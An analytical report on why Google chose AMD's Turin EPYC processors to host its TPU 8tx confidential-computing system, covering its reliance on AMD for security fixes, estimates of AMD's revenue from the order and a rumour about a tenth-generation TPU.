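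Google also had experience with Turin as a host processor for accelerators. In 2025 it previewed G4 machines that combine two Turin processors with eight Nvidia GPUs, according to ServeTheHome's *Google has New NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 8-GPU Instances with AMD EPYC*. Eight GPUs put a heavy load on a host's memory and PCIe connections, so Google would have learned how Turin performs in this role.

Price and supply may have been just as important. Cloud companies buy processors in very large numbers, so a discount or an earlier delivery date could decide between two designs that both meet the technical requirements. The terms between Google and AMD are not public, and the dates show only that AMD's processors were the more mature option at Google when TPU 8tx was in development.

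### Why Turin and not Venice

Google chose AMD's Turin processor over the newer Venice, which uses a more advanced manufacturing process and supports PCIe Gen6. According to TechRadar, ServeTheHome attributed the choice to the TPU's PCIe Gen5 connection. A Gen6 host would not send data to the TPU any faster, because both ends of a link have to run at the same speed.

This is why Google did not need Venice, although a faster host would still have helped customers who run small models for many users or run agents that call other programs at every step.

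ServeTheHome also linked the decision to Google's qualification schedule for 2027. Qualification is the testing a cloud company does before it puts a new server into regular use. It includes checking that the machine works with Google's hypervisor, survives long periods under load and can receive firmware updates safely. This probably means Google would not have finished qualifying Venice until 2027, so waiting for it would have delayed TPU 8tx.

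Google's record with Turin fits that reading. Turin launched in October 2024, and Confidential VMs that used it became generally available about eight months later. If Venice launched in the second half of 2026 and took as long, Confidential VMs that used it would be available in 2027. Adding TPUs would take longer, since Google would have to test the accelerators, their firmware and the new host together.

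Turin already had the main security feature that TPU 8tx needed, so Google would have gained mostly speed by waiting for Venice. It would also have started with a processor whose flaws were less well known. The physical attacks that AMD does not plan to fix would remain a concern on Venice too, unless AMD had changed how it encrypts memory.

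## What the choice means for Google's relationship with AMD

Google already regularly bought AMD's server processors before it announced TPU 8tx. The two companies also competed, because Google's TPUs do the same work as AMD's Instinct GPUs for AI. TPU 8tx makes Google more dependent on AMD in one product. Neither company has published the size of the order, so it is unclear how much AMD will earn from it.

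### A customer that also competes

In April 2025, six months after launching Turin, AMD (2025) announced that two new kinds of Google Cloud machine would run on it. C4D machines do general work such as web serving and data analysis. H4D machines are for scientific computing, and Google can link them into systems with tens of thousands of cores. In Google's tests, C4D did up to 80% more work per virtual processor than the previous generation. Lohmeyer spoke for Google in that announcement and Dan McNamara for AMD, and 19 months later both spoke about TPU 8tx.

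AMD named Google among the cloud companies that launched new Turin machines in the third quarter of 2025. CFOtech Australia's *AMD EPYC chips gain ground across major cloud giants* (2026) lists Google Cloud with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as providers that, according to AMD, expanded their use of EPYC that year.

AMD processors also hosted the Nvidia GPUs in Google's G4 AI servers. ServeTheHome found this notable because Nvidia had been promoting Intel's processors in its own systems.

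Google has shown less interest in AMD's Instinct accelerators. In October 2024 AMD (2024) included Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the organisations whose technical leaders discussed running models on them. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the launch announcement for a rack of 72 Instinct GPUs called Helios, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as customers, but not Google. The list ends with "others", so Google could be a smaller buyer. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs, so Google and AMD now supply accelerators to the same cloud company.

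At an investor conference in December 2025, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, argued that customers can program GPUs for a wider variety of models and tasks than custom chips, the category that includes TPUs. According to the transcript from AMD (2025), Hu expected custom chips to take 20% to 25% of a data centre market worth $1 trillion. That share would be worth $200 billion to $250 billion. AMD can sell host processors into that part of the market, though not its Instinct GPUs.

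AMD earns much less revenue per accelerator from host processors than from GPUs. In July 2026, it estimated that a server with eight of its MI350P GPUs and two EPYC processors would cost about $327,000, or $41,000 per GPU. Two of the largest Turin processors have a list price of about $24,000, which is $3,000 for each of eight accelerators. Some of the server's price pays for memory, networking and the manufacturer's margin, but AMD would probably still earn less if a bank chose TPU 8tx instead of a server full of Instinct GPUs. It would earn more if the bank would otherwise have rented a TPU with an Axion host or an Nvidia GPU with an Intel host.

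### What Google now depends on AMD for

AMD's processor is harder for Google to replace in TPU 8tx than in an ordinary cloud machine, where most customers would hardly notice a switch to Intel because both processors run the same programs. If the system uses SEV-SNP, the hospital's rules for releasing patient records refer to AMD's certificates, firmware versions and attestation report format. With a different processor, every customer would have to rewrite its rules and approve them again.

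TechRadar considers AMD's role in securing TPUs bigger than TPU 8tx's niche position suggests. That is true of security, but it doesn't mean AMD's business with Google is large.

Google also depends on AMD for security fixes. If researchers find another flaw like Fabricked, Google can take the affected machines out of service, but AMD has to write and sign the new firmware for the Secure Processor. Google may catch some flaws early by reviewing that firmware, but it can't install its own fix. AMD's decisions about what to leave unfixed also apply to Google's product. For example, Google can't offer protection against TEE.fail to a customer with a Turin host on its own premises.

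Google could depend on AMD for a long time. In July 2026, AMD showed a roadmap with a new EPYC generation every two years: Turin in 2024, Venice in 2026, Florence in 2028 and Ravenna in 2030. If Google installs its last TPU 8tx machines in 2027 and runs them for six years, it will need security fixes for Turin until 2033, nine years after that processor's launch and three years after Ravenna's. In its statement on TPU 8tx, as Gibson reprints it, AMD does not promise to provide fixes for any particular length of time. A bank that plans to keep a machine in its own building should ask how long they will be available.

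Supply is a smaller concern. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's call with investors on 3 November, reports that managers acknowledged demand was running ahead of supply. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company did not share Intel's difficulty in meeting demand. Both could be right if AMD can fill the orders it has accepted but not all those customers want to place. A shortage of Turin processors would delay TPU 8tx but not Google's larger TPU systems, which use Axion.

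Google could replace AMD's processors in the longer term. Intel now sells processors that can give an accelerator access to protected memory, and Google could build a future Axion on an Arm core that supports realms. The natural time to switch would be with a new TPU generation, when customers would have to approve new hardware anyway. AMD's position is therefore fairly secure while Google sells TPU 8tx, but it could face competition after that.

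### Why the commitment is still narrow

TPU 8tx has a specialised role that doesn't include most of Google's own training or ordinary inference. Google designed TPU 8t and TPU 8i for that work and has kept Axion in both. AMD probably won't supply the processors for TPU 8i Max either, because AMD's statement mentions only TPU 8tx and the company would have had good reason to mention a second system.

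TechRadar also points out that Google did not choose AMD's newest processor. Turin's age is weak evidence that Google values AMD less, however, because other large customers are still choosing Turin. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports Su's statement that Turin is the most widely deployed EPYC generation in public clouds and that the largest providers offer more than 540 types of machine with it. OpenAI picked Turin as the host for its first custom accelerators.

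A test by AMD supports the view that a newer host would do little for a TPU with a PCIe Gen5 connection. AMD kept part of a model's weights in the memory of a Turin host, so an Nvidia GPU had to fetch them over PCIe for every token. The link ran at 89% to 95% of its capacity, while the host used less than 10% of its memory bandwidth. The model generated 148 tokens per second with 6 GB of weights on the host and 62 with 20 GB. AMD projects that a Gen6 link would make generation 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast, but a Gen5 TPU couldn't use the faster link. AMD's best chance to sell Google a newer host will come with a TPU that supports Gen6.

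Google's use of other suppliers also suggests that it chose AMD for a particular job, not as part of a broad alliance. Broadcom has long helped turn Google's TPU designs into finished chips, and MediaTek has recently taken on some of that work. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes a plan for Intel to package TPUs in 2028, which involves joining each chip to its HBM. TSMC, the usual supplier, had no free packaging capacity until after 2027. If the report is right, Google is giving Intel a large role in making TPUs while buying the host processors for TPU 8tx from Intel's main competitor.

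### Why the order can't be sized yet

AMD's revenue from TPU 8tx hosts depends on four numbers:

revenue = (TPUs shipped ÷ TPUs per host) × processors per host × price per processor

A host here is one server, which may contain more than one processor. None of the four numbers is public for TPU 8tx. AMD's statement gives no volume, price or revenue, and the published coverage includes no analyst estimates of them. Other systems give a rough idea of plausible values.

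Each processor probably serves two to four TPUs. TPU 8i has two per processor, and Google's earlier TPU systems have four. G4 servers also have four accelerators per processor, as does Helios, which has 18 EPYC processors for 72 GPUs.

The price is harder to guess. AMD's July slides list the 192-core EPYC 9965, the largest Turin, at $11,988 each in orders of a thousand. Google may well use a different model. The slides recommend fast cores for hosts and large numbers of cores for servers that run agents' programs, and AMD designed the 64-core EPYC 9575F, which runs at up to 5 GHz, specifically to host GPUs. Google also buys too many processors to pay the list price, and its discount is secret.

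The table's low case assumes four TPUs per processor and half the EPYC 9965's list price, while the high case assumes two TPUs per processor and the full list price. The halved price is only an illustration.

| TPU 8tx chips shipped | AMD's revenue, low case | AMD's revenue, high case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $15 million | $60 million |
| 100,000 | $150 million | $600 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |

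For a given number of TPUs, the high estimate of AMD's revenue is four times the low one. The number of TPUs affects revenue far more and is the least certain figure. If TPU 8tx uses the same pod size as TPU 8i, with 1,024 active chips, a single pod would need 256 to 512 processors and bring AMD between $1.5 million and $6 million.

AMD's data centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $34 billion a year at that rate. For the hosts to add 1% to that annual figure, Google would have to ship about 57,000 TPU 8tx chips a year in the high case and 227,000 in the low one. Google's scale of production makes that possible. Intel is reportedly going to package 3 million TPUs in 2028, though these will probably belong to later generations. If a confidential system used 5% of them, its hosts would be worth $225 million to $900 million on the same assumptions.

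These sums also count every host as an extra sale for AMD. That is probably close to the truth where EPYC replaces Axion. It is less accurate if a customer moves confidential work from an EPYC machine it already rents from Google, because Google would then need fewer of those machines.

### Host processors in AMD's business

AMD says that more than ten of the largest cloud companies and leading AI laboratories use EPYC as a host, according to 钛媒体's *AMD：第五代EPYC处理器为谷歌TPU 8tx提供主机基础设施*, a Chinese news brief. 박 adds that the systems include AMD's own GPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and custom chips. The count shows that EPYC is a common choice, but it does not measure volume, since a laboratory with a few EPYC hosts counts as much as one that uses only EPYC. Google would presumably have qualified already through its G4 machines, so TPU 8tx may not have increased the count.

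AMD's overall business is growing very fast. In its July slides, AMD put its share of server processor revenue at 46%. Data centre products brought in 64% of the company's revenue in the third quarter, up from 47% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* reports that AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third.

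AMD also expects its server revenue to double in 2027, Wheatley reports, whereas three months earlier it had forecast growth of more than 70%. AMD attributed the increase to customers' expanded plans and to additional supply it had secured, according to 东方财富网. Su also told investors on the call that AMD had won major orders for hosts from several of the largest model developers and cloud companies, and that these orders would grow over the following quarters. The call took place six days before Google announced TPU 8tx, and AMD must have known about the system by then. Its forecast may therefore already include the Google order, so adding TPU 8tx revenue to the forecast could count that order twice.

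AMD has published no separate forecast for hosts. In its slides, it predicts that the whole market for data centre processors will grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, or just over 50% a year. The slides divide this market into general-purpose servers, servers for agents and hosts for AI accelerators, but give no figure for any of the three, so the forecast is of little use for estimating demand for TPU hosts. It also comes from a company that sells these processors, and much of the growth depends on how many agents companies decide to run.

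Two companies with their own accelerators, OpenAI and Google, have now chosen EPYC to run them, and this is the more useful evidence for AMD. AMD's Helios racks use its processors automatically, but it has to compete to supply hosts for other companies' accelerators. Some of its competitors make those accelerators. Nvidia sells an Arm processor called Vera, and Google has Axion. If more companies used their own processors as hosts, AMD could lose much of the host market as custom chips spread. Google had its own Arm processor and still bought AMD's for TPU 8tx, which AMD can point out to other customers even if the order is small. The example would be more persuasive if Google had chosen EPYC for speed or cost, because a rival Arm processor with confidential computing could remove AMD's main advantage.

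### The rumour about a tenth-generation TPU

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, told its clients of "market chatter" that Google was working with AMD on a tenth-generation TPU. According to the note, the design might put processor cores in the same package as the accelerator. TechRadar repeated this in November from a report by Tom's Hardware. The public account is therefore third-hand, and neither Google nor AMD has confirmed it.

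Such a project would be a much bigger step than TPU 8tx. Google can put a different processor beside its next TPU by designing a new server, but if AMD's cores were inside the package, replacing them would mean redesigning the package. AMD would then supply part of the accelerator itself. But a connection inside the package could be much faster than today's 63 GB/s PCIe link, and it would be much harder for an attacker to physically probe.

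TPU 8tx neither confirms nor refutes the rumour. Its EPYC processors sit in their own sockets, the TPU silicon is the same as in TPU 8t, and AMD had no announced part in designing that silicon. TechRadar thinks the system makes a future collaboration more believable, but it does so only slightly. Google and AMD have shown that they can make an EPYC processor and a TPU work together securely, and that experience would be useful for putting both in one package. But Google had good reasons to choose EPYC for TPU 8tx even if it has no plans with AMD for the tenth generation, so the choice would be about as likely without such plans.
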